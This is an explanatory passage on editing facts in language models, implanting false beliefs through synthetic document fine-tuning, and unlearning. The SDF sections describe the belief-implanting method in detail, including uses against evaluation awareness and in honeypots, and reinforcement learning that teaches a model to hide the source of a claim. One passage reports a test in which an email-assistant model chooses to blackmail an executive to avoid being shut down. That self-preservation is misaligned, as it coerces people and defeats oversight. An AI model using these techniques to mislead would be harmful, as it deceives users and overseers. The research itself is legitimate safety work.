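In the two-dimensional example, protecting one key from an edit changes what another key returns. To protect the key (0.6, 0.8), the edit can act only along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). It can still make (1, 0) return (0, 1), but the key (0, 1), which the plain edit left unchanged, now returns (0.75, 0.25). Protecting both keys would leave no direction free, making the edit impossible. A real block has thousands of dimensions, so many more directions are available, but their number is still limited.

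The guarantee is also approximate. Real keys use nearly every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. Their results on Llama 3 after 2,000 CounterFact edits, in percent, were:

| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
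| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did far better here than the older methods, though on GPT-J, MEMIT also reached 98.6% on the edited prompts. AlphaEdit's score on neighbouring subjects still fell by more than 21 points. The proof covers the sampled keys, which may not include those of neighbouring subjects.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same editing scores as the original paper and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made models worse at reading comprehension and commonsense questions, and disrupted their refusals of harmful requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was inconsistent on newer model families, partly because its code is written for a particular arrangement of the layers.

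### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for the further changes that follow from an edit, which it calls ripple effects. Some of its questions require two steps, such as naming the city of the museum that owns the Mona Lisa. Others check that the edit leaves the subject's unrelated properties unchanged.

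Edited models often failed these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any change to the weights. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that the two-step questions were the hardest. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

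Some of this happens because ROME and MEMIT read the key at the last token of the subject, which a left-to-right model processes before the words that follow. In "The Louvre is in the city of" and "The Louvre first opened in the year", the key at "Louvre" is identical, so the edit adds the same vector in both cases. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, asked MEMIT-edited models other questions about the edited subject. In 70 to 75% of cases, the models gave the newly inserted answer a higher probability than the correct one. They did so in about 20% of cases when asked the same question about a different subject.

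Ye and colleagues argue that an edit request cannot settle such cases, because many different models would give the requested answer but answer other questions differently. Small technical choices can then matter a great deal. MEMIT and its successors usually search for the new value with a high learning rate, which produces abnormally large vectors. Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced the unwanted answers more than a method designed to prevent them did.

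Ye and colleagues also found a more encouraging result when they asked edited models two-step questions as a user would in a chat. Most earlier tests had the model complete a sentence. An LLM judge scored answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact, and Qwen3.5-9B averaged 65.8 after ROME edits, compared with 6.4 without them. In most of its correct answers, the edited model recalled the new fact first and then reasoned from it. Most scores were at the extremes, with 56.7% of answers receiving full marks and 24.2% receiving none. However, Slocum and colleagues found that edits of this kind implant only shallow beliefs, so a model may use a new fact in conversation without holding it firmly.

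### Forecasting which facts will move

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposed that ripple effects come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations, which may not match the connections a person would see between facts. If so, it should be possible to predict ripple effects from the unedited model. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes an early attempt to do this, GradSim, which compares the gradients of two facts.

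Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, use a comparison called CLaRE that takes less compute. CLaRE runs the unedited model on two facts, reads the residual stream at the last token of each subject, and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The vectors come from the last layer that causal tracing identifies, which is layer 9 in Llama 3. They then checked the scores against actual edits, using three models, five editing methods and 1,000 pairs that each matched an edited fact with another fact. Their measures of the ripple included the distance between the model's logits before and after the edit and the change in the log-probability of the original answer.

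The rank correlation between CLaRE's score and the size of the ripple ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ordering, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. CLaRE's score is a real forecast because it requires nothing from the edited model. The objection about layers doesn't apply to this use of causal tracing, because readings from the last traced layer predicted ripples almost as well as readings from the best layer.

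The exact figures warrant caution. Baser and colleagues chose pairs with a wide range of ripple sizes, which are easier to rank than a random sample. Their layer-by-layer analysis also gives lower correlations for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71. The score predicts how far a fact will move but not in which direction.

CLaRE predicts that an edit can affect facts with no obvious connection to the edited one. Among 11,427 facts, GPT-J's representation of Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with those of 1,257 others. One cluster of closely related representations contained facts about 397 subjects, so a developer who checked only facts about the edited subject would miss most of the risk.

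### Editing a fact together with its neighbours

A developer who knows which facts are at risk can plan for them. *Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, the method that *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* proposes, starts by listing facts that should change with the edit and facts that should not. It then chooses the new values vᵢ for all the changing facts at once, by minimising

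Σ −log p(new answer i) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term pushes the values toward producing the right answers. The second keeps each change small, especially when dᵢ is large, which means the fact's key overlaps with one that should stay unchanged. The third keeps two values close together when their keys are close (sᵢⱼ is large), because one matrix cannot easily map similar keys to very different outputs. Before changing the weights, the program checks whether the planned values would produce the new answers and rejects the edit if too many would fail.

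On Llama 3, the method got 72.1% of logical consequences right, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method. It scored 72.4% on the subject's other properties, against 58.7%. It rejected 3.7% of requests, which lowered its success on the edits themselves to 96.2%, about three points below the best alternative. The method also depends on the lists of neighbours, about 90% of which had no errors among the entries checked in an audit across three datasets.

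### Editing models that do not write from left to right

All these methods were built for models that produce one token after another. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with left-to-right models of similar size. In both kinds of model, causal tracing pointed to the early and middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, and edits with one-token answers worked well.

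Edits to the diffusion models worked less well for longer answers. With four-token answers, the success rate was 27% for LLaDA and 34% for Dream, compared with 89% for Llama 3 and 95% for Qwen2.5. The adapted MEMIT chose its new value with every position in the answer blank, but a diffusion model writing "Inter Miami" may fill in "Miami" first and then have to predict "Inter" from a partly completed answer, which the edit did not account for. In 33 to 53% of the cases where LLaDA had originally predicted every token correctly, revealing one correct token made it get a later one wrong.

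Park and Jo then included randomly chosen, partly completed answers in the search for the new value, without changing the formula for the weights. Success on four-token answers rose to 73% for LLaDA and 80% for Dream. A developer relying on CounterFact would probably have missed the problem, because about 98% of its answers are one token long.

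## Can training on documents make a model believe something false?

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat a claim as true. The model learns the claim as it learned most of its knowledge, by predicting text that relies on it. SDF usually produces a firmer belief than a prompt or a direct edit, which replaces one association, such as the city where the Louvre stands. But SDF works poorly for blatant falsehoods and has its own side effects.

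### From a claim to a training set

Slocum and colleagues implanted claims including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The process starts with a universe context, which spends several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, including evidence for the claim and its consequences. For the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, the universe context includes an invented researcher, a brain-scan study and a hedge fund that profited from the discovery.

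A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It proposes several ideas for each type, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a pipeline with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, or 33,000 ideas in total. The pipeline produced between 1 and 10 documents for each idea.

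Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 per claim to generate. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA by ordinary next-token prediction. They also began each synthetic document with a fixed tag that they left out of the loss, so the model learned to bring up the claim mainly after the tag. Without these precautions, models mentioned the implanted subject far too often. For example, a model trained on false claims about the drug Relyvrio might mention the drug when a user asks about careers in healthcare policy.

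Belief increased when the documents stated the claim more directly and agreed better with the universe context, but making them more realistic had little effect. Crediting the claim to famous institutions worked no better than crediting it to invented ones. Varied documents barely improved answers to direct questions, but they made the model much more likely to use the claim in indirect reasoning. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with the least plausible claims.

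Variety is hard to get from a language model. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in their synthetic data. They added random names to the prompts and gave the model a list of things to avoid.

### Why researchers implant falsehoods

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, describe several uses of SDF. A researcher can make a model believe it is not being tested, to see whether it behaves worse. SDF can also help build honeypots, which are situations that tempt a misaligned model to reveal itself, or models with hidden flaws for auditors to find. Developers could replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Researchers also use SDF to shape how a model responds to later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents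 in one such attempt.

These uses require a model to act on the claim, not just recite it. They might also fail if models learned about SDF and became suspicious. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before implanting false claims. The extra training did not make the implanting less effective.

### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They compared SDF with their best system prompt and with AlphaEdit, the direct editing method. For AlphaEdit, they split each universe context into single-sentence edits.

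The tests of generality check whether the model uses the claim without being asked about it. For the cake claim, the model had to write smart-oven software, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and SDF models usually applied the claim. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. The key it uses for a subject also depends on the words before it in the sentence, so long and complicated sentences produce a poor key.

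Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models would keep the false claim when challenged. They told the models that they had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models usually kept it and sometimes argued back with details from the universe context. Extra reasoning made little difference. One model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

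For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or SDF, the probe classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter version, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller Llama model. They trained probes to pick out the implanted falsehoods on some subjects, then tested them on a subject left out of training. These probes detected most of the false claims, whichever method had implanted them, and missed only the most plausible SDF claims.

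| Kind of claim | Example | Result of SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Model uses and defends it; strict probes miss every case |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Model uses and defends it; strict probes miss three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Model usually uses and defends it; strict probes detect it |
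| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Model uses it in some tasks but often rejects it under scrutiny; strict probes detect it |

A developer can partly predict these results before generating any documents. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief after SDF. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted belief less accurately.

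Across models with 1 to 72 billion weights, SDF also made the larger ones believe the claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

### How far a claim spreads

An implanted claim can affect beliefs that are only indirectly related to it. The false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Claims learned only from English documents also appeared in a model's answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

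Sometimes, however, an implanted claim affects too little of what a model does. Højmark and Scheurer, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that their models could recall an implanted claim when asked but often did not use it while carrying out a task.

Højmark and Scheurer got better results when the documents resembled the task. Suppose a developer wants a model to write more cautious code because it believes European regulators prefer it. General documents about the regulators may have no effect when the model revises a TypeScript program, but documents about European rules for revising TypeScript programs may work. Højmark and Scheurer also stopped using the tag, and in some experiments the web pages, because these precautions keep a claim out of irrelevant tasks but can also keep it out of relevant ones.

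### Documents that label the claim as false

Training can make a model believe a claim even when the documents say it is false. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified the false parts. The notices weakened belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims. Mayne and colleagues (2026), who call this failure negation neglect, found that belief in false claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after training on documents that labelled them false.

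The models can understand such warnings. When Slocum and colleagues put the documents in a prompt and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily recognised the documents as false. But training rewards a model only for predicting the text, which it can do well either by learning to write "450°F" after a warning or by learning that cakes bake at 450°F. Training on these documents doesn't penalise the second solution, which also affects answers given without a warning.

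Models may also represent negation poorly. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, using a truth probe fitted to simple statements about cities and countries. On negated statements, the probe's readings depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". This can only be part of the explanation, because Slocum and colleagues trained a finished assistant, and *Represented but misread* found that assistant training corrected the models' answers to negated statements. The notices also worked for blatant falsehoods, so the models did not ignore them completely.

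Models can also mishandle negation in prompts. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that when a question was negated, recent models still gave the original answer in 37 to 71% of cases, for instance answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. So a warning works better in a prompt than in training data, but it can still fail there.

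Slocum and colleagues found one way to train a model on false claims without making it believe them. They used conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted on the claims. They suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents was less effective, so the format of the data matters as well as the wording.

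### One model for any claim

Ordinary SDF requires a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to believe whatever claim appears in a special field of its system prompt. Each training example puts a claim in the field and follows it with a document written as if the claim were true. The loss is computed only on the document. After training, a researcher can put a new claim in the field and use the model normally.

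Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge, so they counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the field or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. Training on documents alone made the model act on false claims even when the field was absent. To prevent this, they also trained it on ordinary questions paired with the original model's answers, with the field missing, empty or filled with something irrelevant.

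The main tests of the method used Qwen3-8B. On simple questions about claims the model had never seen, the belief rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase beyond 100 claims added about 10 percentage points. The same language model wrote both the training and test claims, which probably made the test easier. On claims from two public datasets, belief rose from about 16% after 100 training claims to about 60% after 4,000.

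The method looks less promising on a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. It seems to have mostly followed the field as an instruction.

The beliefs were also weaker under pressure than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, the user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted its claim. The original Qwen3-8B still made the false claim after both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%.

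Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim without mentioning its source, and 0 otherwise. This raised the share of claims that survived both rebuttals to 55%, but it made the belief rate harder to trust, because the reward was almost identical to the measure of belief and a model can earn it by learning to hide where the claim came from. In one early run, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing while its belief rate reached 100%.

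For more independent evidence, they used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's intermediate activations make it more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words at the end of the special field were words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model averaged 0.53 such words after a false claim and 0.007 after a true one. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so its activations no longer seemed to mark the false claims as false.

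This evidence has limits too. Training also reduced the count for false statements outside the field, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may have become less sensitive to falsehood in general. Before reinforcement learning, the count for a claim was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with whether the model would defend it.

A trial in a safety test gave little sign of practical value. In the test, the model was an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The trained Qwen3.6-27B chose blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added claim, and in 8 of 120 when the field contained a claim that the situation was real. The training had also changed the behaviour that the test was supposed to measure, since the original model chose blackmail in 121 of 240 runs and the trained one in only 33 of 240.

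### Confusing real and invented things

Synthetic documents often describe invented companies, people and products as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that training on these documents can make a model treat other invented things as real, including ones the documents never mention. The researchers call this reality drift.

One study used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to give Qwen3-14B hidden behaviours, such as a concern for animal welfare. It asked models whether a named thing was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. On average, the probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, was real rose from 3% to 53% after training, and for Harry Potter it rose from 1% to 55%. The average gap in this probability between real things and made-up names fell from 87 percentage points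 to 31.

The size of the effect varies. Sutradhar and Roger ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B after training it on single false claims with ordinary SDF. The gap between real things and newly invented ones fell from 94 points to 62, but the gap between real things and famous fiction fell only from 99 to 93. In their prompt-conditioned model, the gap between real and newly invented things was still 84 points.

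Nutter and colleagues also used truth probes, which again showed a narrower gap between real and made-up things. But in the probes' readings, real things mostly looked less real than before, whereas in the model's answers, made-up things looked more real.

Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF interferes with the training that turned the model into an assistant. When they trained a model on the documents first and gave it assistant training afterwards, there was almost no reality drift. But a developer who does this has to repeat the assistant training after every change to the documents. They propose a cheaper approximation called grafting, which learns the change on the model as it was before assistant training and adds it to the finished assistant:

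grafted weights = assistant weights + (early weights after SDF − early weights)

They tested it with five false claims on Qwen3-14B. In the table, decisiveness measures how consistently the model chooses between pairs of options, from 0 (every choice is a coin toss) to 100 (every choice is certain).

| Measure | Original | Ordinary SDF | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false claims (%) | 9.8 | 92.8 | 81.8 |
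| General abilities (score out of 100) | 78.9 | 63.6 | 78.1 |
| Gap between real and made-up things (points) | 87.3 | 67.4 | 80.5 |
| Decisiveness | 65.3 | 30.6 | 60.1 |

The grafted model believed the claims somewhat less, but this doesn't seem to explain its milder damage, because an earlier version of the ordinary SDF model, with a belief rate of 84.2%, was already damaged about as much as the later one. Grafting can also weaken the intended effect. When Nutter and colleagues implanted hidden behaviours in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the model scored 74.6 for showing them with ordinary SDF and 42.5 with grafting.

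The tag that Slocum and colleagues put before each document also removes much of the drift. On Qwen3-14B, it lowered the average probability the model gave to made-up things being real from 59% to 28%, but the score for the intended behaviour fell by about 13 points.

Reality drift makes experiments with SDF harder to interpret. If researchers train a model to lie about one subject and it starts saying false things about others, they need to know whether the lying spread or the training damaged the model's ability to tell what is real.

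### Is "belief" the right word?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether SDF models are only pretending to believe their training documents by comparing them with an ordinary model prompted to pretend that a false claim was true. The prompted model answered direct questions much as an SDF model would. When told to examine its own reasoning, it often dropped the claim, while SDF models usually kept it. "Belief" therefore captures a real difference between SDF models and a model that is pretending.

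The strict probes still flag most of the falsehoods in SDF models, but Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes partly detect traces of the synthetic documents' style, which uses unusually many words expressing surprise. A model can therefore represent a claim differently without disbelieving it.

The word "belief" fits less well when a model's behaviour depends on how someone asks. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Calling this a belief would lead us to predict, wrongly, that the model would accept the law in both cases. It is more accurate to specify the tasks in which the model uses the claim.

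Sutradhar and Roger say that a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as if the claim were true. They do not use the word for claims about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested, because they measured only whether its behaviour changed, and a model that goes along with what it has been told could behave the same way.

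## Can knowledge be removed from a trained model?

Editing and false documents both replace an old claim with a new one, whereas unlearning is meant to remove knowledge without replacing it. Developers want this for private data, copyrighted text and information that could help someone build a weapon. They can usually stop a model from stating the information, but further training often brings much of it back. Keeping the material out of the original training data gives more durable results, although it has drawbacks too.

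### Three aims

The easiest aim is to stop the model from stating the knowledge. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about a virus achieves this, even if its weights still store everything it learned. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods by whether they are meant to suppress behaviour in this way or to remove the knowledge itself.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose the year had been 1949, and a developer trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should be no different, apart from chance variation in training. In symbols,

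I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The mutual information I measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

A more demanding aim is for the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the material. The standard comparison is with a model trained from scratch without it, but Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that "the material" can mean two things. If a publisher wants one article about influenza deleted, a model retrained without it would still know about influenza from thousands of others, so the original model may need almost no change. If the developer wants the model to know nothing about influenza, the comparison model must have seen none of those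 articles, and the change has to be large. They call the first case untraining and reserve "unlearning" for the second.

Some unlearning methods cannot reliably match a retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) analyses two linear models trained on the same data in different orders. Unlearning by gradient ascent, described below, drives the two models apart exponentially fast, so they cannot both end up near the same retrained model.

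### Raising the loss and scrambling the activations

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. The developer collects a forget set of texts and changes the weights to raise the model's loss on them. The trouble is that this loss has no upper limit. In ordinary training, the push on the weights fades as the correct token becomes likely. In reverse, it grows stronger as the token becomes less likely, and it eventually wrecks the model. Gradient difference restrains it with a retain set of texts that the model should still predict well:

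loss = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

The number α sets the weight given to the retain set. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes several gentler related methods. For example, negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set's answers as the rejected responses in a preference comparison.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations instead. It picks a random vector u and trains the model so that, on forget texts, the residual stream h at a chosen layer moves towards a multiple of u. On retain texts, h should stay where it was:

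loss = ‖h_new(forget text) − c·u‖² + α ‖h_new(retain text) − h_old(retain text)‖²

The constant c sets the length of the target vector. When the forbidden subject comes up, the later layers receive input with little useful information.

*TULIP* (2026) argues that unlearning should remove only the computation that forms a fact and preserve the later layers' ability to put it into words. The paper bases this on experiments that moved activations from a model that knew a fact into one that had never learned it. The second model could put the fact into words equally well.

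### Erasing a concept from an image generator

A prompt influences an image generator's picture by changing the noise the generator predicts at each step. The method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses this effect to erase a concept using only the concept's name, without example pictures, as *ACE* (2025) explains.

To erase guns, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the generator. The copy predicts the noise in the same half-finished picture twice, once with the prompt "gun" and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the predictions is the effect of the word. The developer then trains the working model so that its prediction for "gun" matches

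target = empty prediction − η × (gun prediction − empty prediction)

Suppose the frozen copy's prediction at one point in the picture is 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "gun". If η is 1, the target is −0.1. Training repeats this for many pictures and noise levels until the word "gun" pushes the picture away from guns. Other methods use a different target. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the general approach as matching the prediction for the unwanted concept to the prediction for another concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips the training and calculates a change to the matrices that bring the text into the picture, much as direct editing does for facts.

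These methods may change how a model responds to a word without removing its ability to draw what the word names. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that, after light fine-tuning, models treated with ESD or UCE could again draw the erased objects in high quality. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that erasure can weaken even when users adapt a model for ordinary purposes without targeting the erased concept, such as teaching it to draw a particular subject from a few photographs.

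Li and colleagues trace this partly to certain attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, whose outputs barely change during fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of these heads were closer to the original model's than the outputs of other heads were. Their own method makes the erasure outside these heads, which made it last better.

### How far the damage spreads

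Most tests of unlearning check a model on the forget set (the material it should lose) and on a broad exam of general knowledge, but not on related topics. A model that has unlearned anthrax might do well on the exam but have lost much of its knowledge of immunology. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measures how unlearning affects knowledge of these related topics.

They started from the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A language model assigned each of the 1,273 questions to a Wikipedia topic, which gave 584 seed topics. For each seed, a search program ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning. For *Influenza B virus*, the nearest include other flu viruses, rhinoviruses come somewhere between ranks 50 and 100, herd immunity between 250 and 500, and articles beyond 500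 are mostly irrelevant. The language model then extracted facts from each article and wrote five questions about them, for 352,961 different questions in all. The ripple effect at a given distance is the average accuracy of the original model minus that of the unlearned model:

ripple(x) = average of [accuracy before − accuracy after] over topics at distance x

Paid volunteers checked the distances. Shown one close and one distant topic, they picked the closer one 85 to 97% of the time.

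Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most on topics near the target and less on more distant ones. Under ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that is ignorant of the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later tampering, caused steep losses that persisted even for remote topics. The results also depended on when unlearning stopped. Accuracy under RMU kept falling as unlearning went on, while under ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered.

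After unlearning, models also did far worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues infer that the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. Part of the gap could come from how the questions were written, since experts wrote the WMDP questions and a language model wrote the new ones from Wikipedia.

The curves were nearly the same on different base models, which is the most useful result for forecasting side effects. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the ripple is a property of the method. If so, a developer could measure a method's curve on one model and expect about the same curve on another. The evidence is good for ELM, which they compared on four model families with 7 to 34 billion weights, but weaker for RMU, which they compared on two. The curves are also averages, so they don't show which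 individual facts will be affected.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) found a less consistent pattern in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They measured how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the model's loss to each weight, on the target subject, on neighbouring subjects and on general text. RMU barely changed this sensitivity in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. In two Llama models the change was largest on the target, and in Zephyr it was at least as large on the neighbouring subjects. The two findings can both be true, because changes in sensitivity are a poor guide to changes in accuracy. Across 12 methods, how strongly the sensitivity change favoured the target was almost uncorrelated (−0.13) with how strongly the accuracy loss did. But the findings do show that knowing which method was used isn't enough to predict what happens inside a new model.

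### Does the knowledge come back?

Much of a model's knowledge usually remains in its weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger tested this with facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They had a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on some, and tested it on the rest. Learning the date of one event cannot teach a model the date of another, so any improvement on the rest must come from information still in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tested, provided that unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

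Other studies also find that unlearned knowledge can return. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training quickly relearned the material, while a model retrained without it resisted relearning better. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising the keywords in a prompt can recover much of the knowledge without changing the weights. It concludes that unlearning methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to ruin the model's general abilities.

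Ataee and Triantafillou's results fit this description. After modest retraining, accuracy on the target questions rose by 27 percentage points in models treated with RMU, but by about one point at most in those treated with gradient ascent or gradient difference. The latter recovered so little only because unlearning had badly damaged them, so a developer who looked only at recovery would have ranked them as the safest.

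### Removed or hidden?

The argument that present methods mostly hide knowledge is based on these recoveries. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) add evidence from inside the models in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They audited 398 unlearned models that were supposed to forget a set of invented authors, using the Jacobian lens to look for an author's name in the activations when the model did not output it. In 85% of the models, the name was more accessible than in a model that had never been trained on the authors.

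There is also evidence of real removal. Lee and colleagues measure it by transplanting activations into the original model, which knows the fact. At each layer, they replace its activations with those of a model that never learned the fact and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. They then do the same with the unlearned model's activations:

erasure at a layer = fall with unlearned activations / fall with never-trained activations

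If the falls are 0.5 and 2, unlearning has erased a quarter of what that layer held. The score averages this fraction over layers, giving more weight to those that hold more of the fact, and runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). When Song and colleagues retrained models that scored close to 1, they recovered 2.5% of the forgotten answers after unlearning with gradient difference and none after RMU. The settings can matter as much as the method, since the same two methods produced low scores with other settings, and retraining then recovered 80% and 70% of the answers.

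The models learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on such knowledge overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers most want to remove. The deep deletions therefore show that removal is possible in a favourable case, but after unlearning it is still safer to describe dangerous knowledge from pretraining as hidden rather than removed.

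A stronger test would use independent facts that a model learned in pretraining. After unlearning, researchers would check that the model still works, then retrain it on some of the facts and give the same training to a model that never saw any of them. If both models then did equally badly on the remaining facts, that would be strong evidence of removal, though another recovery method might still succeed. The facts also have to be unguessable, because a capable model can work some things out afresh. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers made three models unlearn well-known algorithms and then gave them problems that needed those algorithms. Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms were recovered by at least one model.

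Song and colleagues' audit can give some warning, before any retraining, of how quickly a model will recover its knowledge. Models with more accessible knowledge tended to recover in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). But the audit did no better than guessing at predicting which facts would return. Song and colleagues suspect that unlearning blocks a shared route to many facts, so retraining on a few reopens it for all. The audit also stopped working when they trained a model to score well on it. The score improved, but the share of answers that returned rose from 28% to 39%.

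### Leaving the material out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version deleted all of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let harmless ones through. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

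In ordinary tests, the filtered models did about as well as models given circuit breaking after training, which, like RMU, scrambles activations on harmful text. But the filtered models withstood over ten times as much further training on the removed subject as earlier safeguards had. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats. Adding false documents about the subject to the training data gave no clear extra protection.

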